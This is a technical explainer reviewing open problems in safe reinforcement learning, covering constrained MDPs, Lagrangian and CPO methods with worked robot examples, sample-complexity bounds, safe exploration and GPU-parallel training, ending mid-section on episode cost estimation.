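# Open problems in safe reinforcement learning: scalability, verification of learned policies and safety under distribution shift

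## What does safe reinforcement learning promise, and which problems do its reviews leave open?

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system to do a task well while keeping specified kinds of harm within limits. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. The method has produced strong players of Go and video games. Researchers also want to use it for cars, drones, power grids and drug dosing, where a bad action can injure somebody. They therefore give the agent a second signal, called a cost, and limit how much of it the agent may accumulate.

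*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defined the field as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where it matters to perform reasonably or to "respect safety constraints during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" is important because it includes methods that respect the constraints in only one of the two processes. The field was small then, but *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) described a literature that had grown from tens of publications to more than a thousand in a few years.

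### A robot, a goal and some hazards

Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks from OpenAI, has become a standard testbed for safe reinforcement learning. It contains many problems such as getting a small wheeled robot to a goal on a flat floor without driving over patches it should avoid.

The *state* is everything that affects what happens next: the robot's position, heading and speed, and the locations of the goal and hazards. The *action* is the command to the wheels. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, which accounts for wheel slip, bumps and other random effects. The *reward* might be one point for every metre of progress towards the goal. Together these make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

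Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its original value.

The rule that picks the actions is the *policy*, written π. On a coarse grid it could be a table with one row per square. A robot with a continuous position and a laser scanner has no such table, so engineers use a neural network: sensor readings go in, wheel commands come out, and a large number of adjustable weights determine the mapping between them. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected discounted reward

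J_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ],

where E averages over everything random, including the starting position, the slip of the wheels and any random choices of the policy itself.

Hazards do not appear in that formula, so if the shortest way to the goal crosses one, the best policy crosses it. The obvious fix is to subtract points for driving over a hazard, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the robot still crosses the hazard, and if it is too large, the robot may do best by sitting still. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) notes that combining reward and cost into one weighted sum requires tuning the weights and still does not guarantee that the resulting policy respects any particular limit.

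### Adding a limit on cost

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, keeps the two apart. It adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit d to the MDP, and asks for the policy that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] is the expected total cost. For the robot, let c be 1 for every time step spent on a hazard and 0 otherwise, and leave discounting of the cost aside for now. A limit of d = 25 then allows 25 hazard steps per episode on average, an episode being one run from start to finish. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit. The policies that meet all the limits form the feasible set, and the theory assumes that this set is not empty.

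The best policy under a CMDP may deliberately drive over hazards on some runs. Suppose the robot can take a short route that earns 10 points and spends 50 steps on hazards, or a long route that earns 6 points and touches none. If the limit is an average of 25 hazard steps per run, a robot that always takes the same route must take the long one and earns 6 points. A robot that chooses its route by coin toss meets the limit exactly and earns 8 points on average. Altman showed that in finite problems an optimal policy never needs a memory of the past, but it may need to randomise in this way.

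He also showed how to find it. If the transition function is known and the states are few, the CMDP reduces to a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve exactly. Its unknowns are the frequencies x(s, a) with which the policy takes each action in each state, and both the reward and the cost are weighted sums of those frequencies. A floor of 100 by 100 squares with eight headings and five actions gives 400,000 unknowns, which is manageable. Adding sixteen laser readings at ten levels each multiplies the number of states by 10^16. For problems that large, researchers use neural networks and approximate methods, most of which multiply the cost by an adjustable weight (a Lagrange multiplier) and raise that weight whenever the policy exceeds the cost limit. These methods no longer give an exact solution or guarantee that the policy stays within the limit.

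### What a limit permits

An expected-cost limit constrains only the average cost, and policies that behave very differently can have the same average. For example, an erratic policy for the robot might have a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 250 in the other 10%, while a steady one touches a hazard for 25 steps in every episode. Both have an average cost of 25 per episode.

| Form of the limit | Erratic policy | Steady policy |
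|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 25 | Meets it (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 250 = 25) | Meets it (25) |
| Cost above 25 in at most 5% of episodes | Breaks it (10%) | Meets it (0%) |
| Any contact with a hazard in at most 20% of episodes | Meets it (10%) | Breaks it (100%) |
| Cost never above 25 in any episode | Breaks it | Meets it |
| No hazard contact at any step | Breaks it | Breaks it |

Which policy is safer depends on the hazard. If the hazard is rough carpet that wears the tyres, the steady policy is fine and the erratic one is a nuisance. If it is a stairwell, both are unacceptable, though the erratic policy avoids it nine times in ten. Choosing a constraint therefore means making an assumption about the kind of harm at stake. Kushwaha and colleagues sort applications by this distinction: a robot arm's torque limit has to hold at every step, because exceeding it once can ruin the hardware,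 while a spacecraft landing needs a bound on the probability of a crash.

In their 2024 review, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui catalogued seven constraint formulations and worked out how they relate. All but one, which limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, fall into two families. The first limits an expected value, either in total or step by step, while the second requires the limit to hold "almost surely", meaning with probability one. Almost-sure constraints are safer by construction but usually lead to less reward because they rule out more policies.

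Some of these forms can be converted into each other. The probability of touching a hazard never exceeds the expected number of hazard steps, so an expected-cost limit of 0.1 guarantees a failure probability of at most 10%. The limit of 25 in the example guarantees nothing about that probability, which can never exceed 1 anyway. The conversion is safe but can be extremely cautious. The erratic policy has a failure probability of exactly 10%, yet its expected cost is 250 times the limit of 0.1.

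Another conversion uses a running budget. If a robot may take at most 25 hazardous steps in any episode, it can count how many it has left, and the requirement becomes that no step uses more than the remaining budget. Wachi and colleagues use this method to turn an almost-sure limit on a total into a limit on each step, which they consider easier to handle in theory and in practice.

Brunke and colleagues divide safety into three levels: hard constraints, which always hold; probabilistic constraints, which hold with a stated probability; and soft constraints, which the method encourages but does not guarantee. Their probabilistic constraint applies to each time step separately, so it is much weaker than a constraint that holds over the whole run with the same probability. If a robot avoids hazards with probability 99.9% at each step, and violations are independent, it has only about a 37%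 chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation.

Discounting can also make a policy look safer than it is. Researchers often set the cost to 1 when the agent enters a failure state it cannot leave, so that J_c without discounting equals the probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, however, a crash that is sure to happen at step 300 appears as a failure probability of about 5%.

Brunke and colleagues place the expected-cost limit at the lowest level of their scheme, where safety is "encouraged". It is also the field's standard formulation and has the best-developed theory and software. When a paper in this area reports that a policy "satisfies the constraint", this most often means that the policy keeps its expected cost within the limit, which is the weakest level of safety in the scheme.

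### Safe while learning, safe once trained, safe in use

The three promises that get confused concern *when* the limit holds.

Safety during training matters when a robot learns on a real floor, because it learns by trial and error and may drive onto a hazard before it can recognise one. Safety of the finished policy concerns how the trained network behaves in the environment where it was trained. Safety in deployment concerns how the same network behaves in a different place or at a later time, for example when the robot's tyres have worn. None of these implies the others. A robot can crash many times in a simulator and still learn a policy that works very well there, and that policy can still fail on a wet floor.

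García and Fernández observed that researchers' safety goals differed with their methods. Those who changed the objective, for example to account for the worst case, mostly wanted a safe final policy and were not concerned with how many accidents happened during training. Those who changed how the agent explores, by giving it a human teacher or demonstrations to start from, were trying to prevent those accidents.

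The survey by Wachi and colleagues gives a rough picture of which methods have safety guarantees. It lists 18 algorithms that learn by interaction under the standard expected-cost limit. Twelve have no theoretical safety guarantee, five have one that applies only after convergence, when learning has settled, and one has a guarantee both during training and after convergence. Of the ten algorithms for almost-sure limits at every step, nine have both guarantees. This comparison overstates the advantage of the stricter methods because, according to Kushwaha and colleagues, safety during learning typically needs extra assumptions, such as well-behaved dynamics or an initial policy already known to be safe. A robot in an unfamiliar building may have neither.

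The reviews do not always agree on what counts as a guarantee. Wachi and colleagues record none for Constrained Policy Optimization, a well-known 2017 algorithm that restricts each update to a small and supposedly safe step. Kushwaha and colleagues say it keeps every intermediate policy within the safety limit, up to a bounded error. Both descriptions are defensible, because whether such a bound counts as a guarantee depends on how large the error can get.

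Two ways to avoid accidents in training altogether are to learn offline, from a fixed record of past data, so that the agent never acts while it learns, and to learn in a simulator. Both are popular because they make training harmless, but they leave all the risk to deployment, when the policy first acts in the real world. The table in Wachi and colleagues' review has marks for safety during training and after convergence, but none for safety in an environment that differs from the training one, an omission typical of how the theory is set up.

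### What the reviews call unsolved

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) covered two decades of methods, theory, applications and benchmarks. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) covered only attempts to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as it should. The six reviews list different open problems because they cover different subjects.

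| Review | Subject | Problems it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández | Risk in reinforcement learning | A general measure of risk; detecting danger early in learning; building models; intractable constrained problems |
| Brunke and colleagues | Robot control | Certificates for more general robots; transfer to real systems; realistic benchmarks |
| Gu and colleagues | The whole field | Very many agents; deployment standards; human values; mismatch between simulation and reality |
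| Wachi and colleagues | Forms of constraint | Algorithms for the more general step-by-step limits; offline learning beyond expected cost |
| Kushwaha and colleagues | CMDPs, one agent or many | Zero violations in training; partial observability; decentralised, competing and changing agents |
| Marzari and colleagues | Proofs about trained policies | Policies with memory; many agents; uncertain environments; rare events; Transformers |

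García and Fernández, whose 2015 list of open problems is the oldest, wanted a measure of risk that would work for any task. They used a small grid world to show why existing measures did not. In it, moves go astray with probability 0.21, entering a goal square earns a reward of 1, and entering an error square ends the episode with no reward. A policy that heads for the error squares as fast as it can has no higher variance in its reward than one that heads for the goal, so variance, then a common measure of risk, does not show that it is more dangerous. The worst-case reward does not show this either, because it is the same for every policy.

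The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) largely settles what counts as unsafe by having a person specify the unsafe events. This is a real advance, but the person must specify them correctly, because even a perfect solver is of little use if the cost function is wrong. Gu and colleagues warn that people misstate what they want, by mistake or out of malice, and that the damage from this is commonly underestimated.

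García and Fernández also objected in 2015 that most risk-averse methods visit dangerous states repeatedly until their estimate of the risk is accurate, and only then avoid them. In 2026, Kushwaha and colleagues began their list of open problems with almost the same concern. They call for algorithms that commit zero violations, or a provably bounded number, throughout training and without a human supervisor. They see very cautious exploration and prior knowledge as known ingredients of a solution, but caution can trap the agent in a mediocre policy, and prior knowledge is often missing. A general solution, they write, "remains elusive, especially for high-dimensional continuous tasks".

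Their other problem for a single agent is partial observability. Suppose a crate blocks the robot's view of part of the floor. Several possible states fit the same sensor readings, some with a hazard behind the crate and some without. Requiring safety in all of them may leave the robot unable to move, while requiring safety with high probability depends on a trustworthy estimate of how likely a hidden hazard is. Brunke and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming direct, if noisy, measurements of the robot's state. Marzari and colleagues encounter it when verifying learned policies. Policies for partly hidden environments usually have a memory whose contents affect their actions. A verifier must therefore consider every memory that a real history could produce, and nobody has a good way of describing that set. Existing methods tend to include memories that could never occur, which leads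 to false alarms.

The general reviews both treat safety with many agents as an open problem, though their emphasis differs. Gu and colleagues ask about a million agents, when ten robots with five actions each already have nearly ten million joint actions. Three of the five problems in the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues also concern groups: vehicles that see only their neighbours, competitors with no common goal, and fleets whose members change over time. Gu and colleagues also raise a problem outside the mathematics, the lack of technical and legal standards for industrial deployment, including the question of who is responsible for an injury. Kushwaha and colleagues list only problems that an algorithm might solve.

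Reviewers' own work can influence which open problems they list. Gu and several colleagues built the multi-agent benchmarks that their review describes, and people who write verifiers will naturally find that policies need verifying. A problem's appearance on one list is therefore weak evidence that it is among the most important. The evidence is stronger when researchers who do different work list the same problem.

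Scale is a recurring problem, but the reviews describe it differently. García and Fernández called many constrained problems computationally intractable for large, random tasks. Gu and colleagues focus on growth in the number of agents, Kushwaha and colleagues on growth in the number of both agents and dimensions, and Marzari and colleagues on larger networks and longer runs. These are different problems, and progress on one may not help with another.

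Almost all the reviews also mention the gap between training and use. García and Fernández reported that heavy optimisation in simulation exploits the simulator's simplifications, so what the agent learns often fails on the real machine. Brunke and colleagues call transfer to real systems a research area in itself, Gu and colleagues say it is still unclear how to handle the mismatch, and Kushwaha and colleagues call for policies that remain safe when the environment changes. Wachi and colleagues mention the gap only in passing, when they recommend offline learning provided that enough data or a faithful simulator is available.

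Most of the reviews treat proof as one technique among several, used to build certificates or shields (layers that block unsafe actions at run time). Only Marzari and colleagues make it their whole subject, and they argue that limited computing power is not the only obstacle. Classical verification of a neural network checks whether any input produces a bad output. But a robot's policy influences which inputs it will see next, and small errors can build up over a long run even if each decision looks sound.

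### Every guarantee assumes an environment

Scalability, verification of learned policies and safety under distribution shift are connected through the transition function P, although they look like separate research programmes and mostly separate groups work on them.

The average cost J_c(π) depends on P as well as on π, although the notation omits P, and training enforces the limit only for the P of the training environment. If the erratic robot moves to a slicker floor, where it slides into a hazard in 20% of episodes instead of 10%, at the same cost of 250 each time, its expected cost rises to 50. That is twice the limit, even though the network's weights are the same and it met the limit in training.

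Mathematical proofs of safety have this limitation too. A typical safety certificate shows that a robot stays in a safe region for every disturbance in a given set, such as wheel slip of up to 10%. On a floor where the wheels slip by 30%, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't show that the robot will stay safe. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure built into the formal problem. Marzari and colleagues find that most verification methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, which are seldom available for real systems.

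Checking a learned policy one decision at a time requires no model of what happens next, but the proof covers only a specified set of inputs. If a dirty lens produces readings outside that set, the proof does not apply to them.

To guard against distribution shift, engineers can try to prove safety under a wider range of conditions, such as wheel slip of up to 30%, dirty lenses and worn tyres. But a wider range leaves fewer actions that are safe in all conditions, so the robot's behaviour becomes more conservative and it may find no permitted way between two hazards. A wider range is also harder to verify. Exact verification of a neural network can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size, and faster approximate methods lose precision as the input region widens and the run gets longer. Engineers can make the proof feasible by using a smaller network, a shorter horizon or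 a narrower range of conditions, but each option gives up some performance or some coverage of the real world.

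## Why do constrained learning methods overshoot their safety limits?

Constrained learning methods often exceed their cost limits even when the environment does not change. Most of them run the current policy before correcting it, so the correction comes after the harm. The correction is also based on a cost estimate from a limited number of runs.

### A price on cost that reacts late

The most common approach is to charge the agent for cost. It replaces the reward r with a penalised reward

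r − λc,

where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)).

Here J_c is the policy's measured cost, d is the limit and α is a step size. The multiplier λ rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. The maximum keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the robot for hitting hazards. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that a high λ at the optimum means the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce the cost.

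The robot from the previous section can take a short route (10 points, 50 hazard steps) or a long route (6 points, no hazard steps), and its limit is 25 hazard steps on average. With a penalty of λ points per hazard step, the short route is better by 4 − 50λ points, so the routes are equally good at λ = 0.08. The robot takes the short route with probability p. In each round, training adds 0.05 × (4 − 50λ) to p, measures the new average number of hazard steps, 50p, and then updates λ with α = 0.002. The table shows every second round, starting from p = 0.1 and λ = 0.

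| Round | Probability of short route | Average hazard steps (limit 25) | Price after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 15.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 35.0 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 45.6 | 0.096 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 36.9 | 0.157 |
| 9 | 0.34 | 17.0 | 0.146 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 4.6 | 0.073 |
| 13 | 0.23 | 11.3 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 30.5 | 0.011 |

The cost passes the limit in round 3 because the penalty weight λ is still zero when the robot discovers that the short route earns more reward. λ then rises, but the short route still scores higher after the penalty until λ reaches 0.08, so the cost keeps climbing until round 5. When the cost finally drops below the limit, λ is about twice what it should be and the robot becomes far too cautious. λ then falls sharply and the cycle starts again. From round 3 to round 14 the average cost is 24.9, just within the limit, although six of those twelve policies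 exceed it.

Changing the step size α doesn't solve the problem. If α is ten times smaller, the robot takes the short route on every run for 15 rounds before the Lagrange multiplier reaches 0.08. A larger α shortens the overshoot, but in real training J_c is an estimate from a sample of runs. Each run in this example has a cost of either 0 or 50, so the estimate is noisy, and a large α makes the multiplier fluctuate with it.

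Many mathematical guarantees for Lagrangian methods apply to the average over training rounds. For example, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) analyses an algorithm that finds the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier in each round, then returns a mixture that picks one of these policies at random. In the two-route example, the policies would jump between always taking the short route and always taking the long one, and only the mixture would come close to the best permitted reward. An engineer who deploys the last policy, as is usual, would get one that always takes the same route.

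*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) proves that the last policy also converges in a penalty method that trains an agent to explore as widely as its constraints allow. The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. In a simulation where the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart, the method met its constraints more consistently than another method, PDPG, across 2,500 policies saved late in training.

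### Small steps with a loose bound

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) removes the lag by calculating the multiplier from scratch at every update. Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced the method in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), and they also wanted to predict a new policy's cost before adopting it.

Their prediction uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a). This is the extra future cost that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then returns to its old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. The difference in cost between a new policy π′ and an old policy π is exactly

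J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the average is over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there. But the agent has not yet run π′, so it doesn't know which states those are. CPO substitutes the states that the old policy visited. This works well if the two policies behave similarly, so CPO allows them to differ by at most a small amount δ on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

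The substitution introduces an error, and Achiam and colleagues proved how large it can get:

J_c(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)².

The quantity ε_C is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, that results from choosing actions by the new policy. If δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, this change is at most a tenth of the cost of one step on a hazard, but the possible overshoot is 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so even a robot that spent every step on a hazard would satisfy the bound.

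The allowed overshoot is large mainly because the horizon is long. With γ = 0.9, the same δ and ε_C allow an overshoot of 1.3 out of a possible 10, which is a useful guarantee. Smaller steps also help, but if ε_C stayed the same, cutting the allowed overshoot from 140 to 1.4 would require a δ of one millionth. Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter update that keeps every policy within the limit if the initial policy is, but they set it aside because its steps would be too small to be practical. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends their analysis, also finds that the guarantee loosens as γ approaches 1. It adds that neither analysis includes the error from estimating costs and advantages from a limited number of runs.

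In practice, CPO relies on further approximations and repairs. It treats the cost as a linear function of the network's weights, then shrinks the proposed step until the estimated cost is acceptable. If the policy is so far over the limit that no permitted step would bring it back within the limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost. In most of their tasks, Achiam and colleagues also created a safety margin by adding to the cost the predicted probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state.

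CPO worked well in simulation. A point-like robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, and the first two also had to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO stayed close to the safety limit throughout training, while a Lagrangian method usually finished within the limit but swung above or below it during training. In one task, the four-legged robot appeared safe until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its constraint cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations by the point-like robot, but it could also cut the reward substantially. Fixed penalties did even worse. With a penalty of 1, the four-legged robot incurred enormous constraint costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

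The ranking changed in 2019, when OpenAI released Safety Gym. Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam, who co-invented CPO, and Dario Amodei found that Lagrangian versions of standard algorithms met the safety limits more reliably than CPO, whose approximation errors tended to leave it above them. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from simple simulated robots and seven-year-old software.

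Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues made a more recent comparison in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a simulated humanoid to squat without dropping its base below 0.4 metres. They ran CPO with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the same values as in the calculation above, and a Lagrangian version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm robotics researchers use most often. Their own method beat CPO on both reward and safety. It beat the Lagrangian method on safety but earned about the same reward, which suggests that the Lagrangian method also earned more than CPO. The comparison covers only one task with five random seeds, and the researchers were promoting their own method.

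### The data cost of meeting a limit exactly

Better algorithms can reduce the overshoot, but an agent that learns about its environment from samples will always be slightly wrong about its costs. Vaswani and colleagues worked out how much data the agent needs for its final policy to come within ε of the best permitted reward, both under *relaxed feasibility*, where the policy may exceed the cost limit by up to ε, and under *strict feasibility*, where it may not exceed the limit at all.

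Their agent has a simulator that it can start from any state with any action. For S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is

relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem with no constraint, so adding a constraint requires almost no extra samples if small violations are acceptable. The strict figure is higher and depends on the Slater constant ζ, which is the difference between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

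Halving ζ, the gap between the safety limit and the safest policy's cost, quadruples the data needed in the strict case. With γ = 0.99, the strict case needs (100/ζ)² times as much data as the relaxed case. If the limit is 25 and the robot can avoid hazards entirely, ζ is 25 and the strict case needs 16 times as much data. If the safest policy still has a cost of 12.5, it needs 64 times as much, and if that cost is 24, it needs 10,000 times as much.

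This is because the agent needs a safety margin. To be sure of staying within the limit despite its errors, it must aim for a slightly lower one. It can always lower its cost by m by following the safest policy on a fraction m/ζ of its runs. At worst it loses all the reward on those runs, which is at most 1/(1 − γ) per run when each step earns at most 1. The loss is then at most m/(ζ(1 − γ)) on average, so the margin can be at most ε(1 − γ)ζ if this bound is to stay within ε. The agent must know its costs at least that precisely, and doubling the precision of an estimate takes four times as much data.

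When the limit is zero hazard steps, no policy can go below it, so ζ is zero and the strict formula gives no finite answer. Gu and colleagues observe that, in practice, a limit of zero can lead to very poor reward.

Even the relaxed figure is large for modest problems. The coarse grid in the previous section has 400,000 state-action combinations. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 1 out of a maximum possible reward of 100, the formula gives 400 billion samples. The formula counts every combination separately and covers the worst possible environment. A neural network can learn much faster because it carries over what it learns in one state to similar ones, but these proofs don't apply to it.

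Liu, Li and Yang (2026) showed in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that an agent that has to reach each state by acting, as a robot in the real world does, needs about as much data as one that can start from any state. With episodes of H steps, it needs SAH³/ε² episodes in the relaxed case and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) in the strict case. These match the best known lower bounds if H is treated as the counterpart of 1/(1 − γ). The factor of 1/ζ² also appears in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), where agents are judged on their long-run average reward with no discounting.

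Less is known about problems with infinitely many states. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) assumes that the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear functions of k known features. The sample bounds then don't depend on the number of states. They are k²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) for relaxed feasibility and k²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. The relaxed bound is within a factor of 1/(1 − γ) of the best possible, and Liu, Yang and Vaswani conjecture that the strict one is similarly close. The linearity assumption is strong because someone must supply the features, whereas neural networks are attractive mainly because they learn their own.

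### Why zero violations need prior knowledge

Strict feasibility applies only to the final policy the algorithm returns. The policies it tries while collecting data may still break the limit, and on a physical robot those violations count as accidents.

No algorithm can rule out safety violations without knowing something about the environment in advance. Suppose a robot faces two doors that its sensors cannot tell apart, and one opens onto a stairwell. Any algorithm that sends the robot through a door will send it down the stairs half the time. More data would help, but the robot can only get it by opening a door. In their paper on online learning, Liu and colleagues list the kinds of knowledge that other researchers have assumed: a safe action in every state, a safe policy whose cost is known, or a safety function that varies regularly from place to place.

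With a safe starting policy, the robot can try a new policy on a small fraction of its runs. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and the safe policy averages 5 hazard steps per run. The new policy can cause at most 1,000, so if the robot uses it on 2% of runs, the expected number of hazard steps per run is at most 24.9. This is acceptable for rough carpet but not for a stairwell, where even one bad run is unacceptable.

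Smoothness lets the robot infer whether places it has not visited are safe. If slopes of up to 10 degrees are safe, and the slope never changes by more than 5 degrees per metre, a robot that measures 4 degrees can safely move one metre in any direction. It then measures again, gradually enlarging the area known to be safe. The method fails at the top of a staircase, where the slope changes abruptly.

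The third kind of knowledge is a model of how the robot moves. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on ATACOM, an existing method that uses equations for the robot's motion and its limits to alter each command before the robot carries it out. The method first cancels any drift that would take the robot over a limit. It then scales down the part of the command that points towards the limit and leaves movement along the limit unchanged. Ordinary learning algorithms can run on top of this layer because it makes every command they produce safe.

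The original version also scaled down commands that pointed away from a limit, so a robot that got close to one had difficulty moving away. This helps explain why safe exploration is often slow. Magliano and colleagues apply the correction for each limit only if a command would bring the robot nearer to it. In simulated control tasks, this made learning considerably faster and sometimes improved the final policy. They claim the same safety guarantee as for the original method, assuming that the model and the constraints are perfect.

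Constrained learning needs no model, but it is safe only at convergence, and then only in probability, so accidents can happen while it learns. The alternative is a family of methods that need accurate equations, which engineers may have for a robot arm but not for a cluttered room full of people.

### Correcting a step before it crosses the limit

Mestres and colleagues try to keep every policy close to the limit during training without a model of the robot. Their method, robust safe gradient flow, changes how the algorithm updates the network's weights. Let V = J_c − d be the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit, which is negative when there is room to spare, and let ∇V be the direction in which a change of weights raises the cost fastest. At each update the method looks for the change ξ that is closest to what ordinary reinforcement learning would do, among those that satisfy

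αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where α and β are positive constants. When the policy is well within its limit, αV is strongly negative and the update may raise the cost. As the room runs out, the permitted rise shrinks to nothing, and a policy that is over the limit must reduce its cost. The last term allows for the fact that the cost may curve upwards along the way.

If the algorithm knew V and ∇V exactly and took small enough steps of size h, each update would satisfy

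V_new ≤ (1 − αh)V.

For example, with αh = 0.1, a policy 10 units below its limit would still be at least 9 units below it after the update. The policy could approach the limit but never cross it. A Lagrangian method, by contrast, starts to raise its multiplier only after the policy has crossed the limit.

In practice, an algorithm has to estimate both quantities from a number of runs. Mestres and colleagues prove that the policy then stays, with high probability, within a certain distance of the limit throughout training. If it starts out unsafe, its excess cost decays to that distance. Part of the distance comes from systematic bias in the estimates, and the rest shrinks as the number of runs grows. An engineer can meet the original limit by subtracting the distance from it in advance, but this requires a reliable estimate of the bias. The probability that the guarantee fails also adds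 up over the updates, so longer training needs better estimates.

The method was tested on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, using policies trained on thousands of simulated robots in parallel. The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl. While walking, for example, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high and its centre of pressure between its feet, and while crawling it had to keep its head and base below 0.2 metres. The drone flew to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. In simulation, the method violated its constraints much less often than ordinary PPO, with comparable task performance. Both sets of policies then ran on the physical robots without further training, and the drone dodged the obstacles and stayed in its arena.

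The hardware results are demonstrations without measured failure rates, so they show that the policies can work but not how often they fail. On the squatting task, ordinary PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well as the new method when the penalty had the right weight. The new method avoided the need to find that weight, which varied greatly from task to task. All the learning took place in simulation, where a violation harms nobody, so the experiments made no practical use of the method's main attraction, safety during training.

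Mestres and colleagues admit their experiments do not meet the conditions of their theorems. They used fewer runs per update than the theorem requires and did not satisfy its limit on step size. They also relied on standard shortcuts that bias the estimates, without tight bounds on that bias. In the crawling task they tightened the height limit from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, although the analysis covers only a fixed constraint. They describe the guarantees as loose compared with the safety they observed.

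The settings for the squatting task show how loose the paper's formula is. The policy network had more than 160,000 weights, and each of its roughly 6,000 updates used 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots. Even if the estimates had no bias and no component of the estimated gradient exceeded 1, the formula would require more than 200 billion runs per update to keep the possible excess cost below 1 throughout training with 99% confidence.

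The constraint used in the experiments also differs from the one in the theory. The theory can handle a direct limit on the probability of any violation during a run, but this tended to stall learning, perhaps because it gives the agent so little feedback. The researchers therefore limited a discounted total cost, and proved that this limits the probability of a violation as well. For the humanoid they aimed at a probability of 10%, with γ = 0.99 and 500 decisions per run. At those values their formula gives an upper bound of about 3, which guarantees nothing because a probability can never exceed 1. Discounting is again the cause, since a fall near the end of the run adds very little to the total. They note that a stricter cost limit would restore the 10% guarantee. At these settings, the permitted cost per step would have to be about 30 times smaller.

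## Do constrained methods still work on large problems?

The robot with two routes has one body, one cost limit and a choice described by a single number. A larger problem can mean more simulated experience per hour, more limits, more agents or a bigger model, and constrained methods handle some of these better than others. They run well on fast simulators once researchers fix how the methods estimate cost. They also run on models with billions of weights, although there they limit a learned estimate of harm. They become overcautious under several limits at once, and nobody has come close to the number of agents that Gu and colleagues ask about.

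### Thousands of simulators at once

A GPU can simulate thousands of copies of a robot in parallel. Training programs usually run each copy for a few steps, update the policy, and then continue each copy from where it stopped. Ordinary reinforcement learning works well this way, because the reward over a few steps plus a prediction of the reward that follows is enough to improve the policy. But a cost limit applies to the total over a whole episode, and the copies may not finish a single episode between updates.

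Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, used episodes of 1,000 steps and updated the policy after every 10. If all copies of the environment start together, the first update uses only steps 1 to 10, and the second uses only steps 11 to 20. An episode's total cost is therefore available only once every 100 updates, or five times in a 500-update training run, and the algorithm has to reuse the old total in between. Even a new total is misleading, because it combines ten steps from each of 100 successive policies. Suppose the policy gets steadily worse over those updates, from 5 hazard steps per episode to 45. The finished episode would contain about 25 hazard steps, right at the limit, even though the current policy would cause 45.

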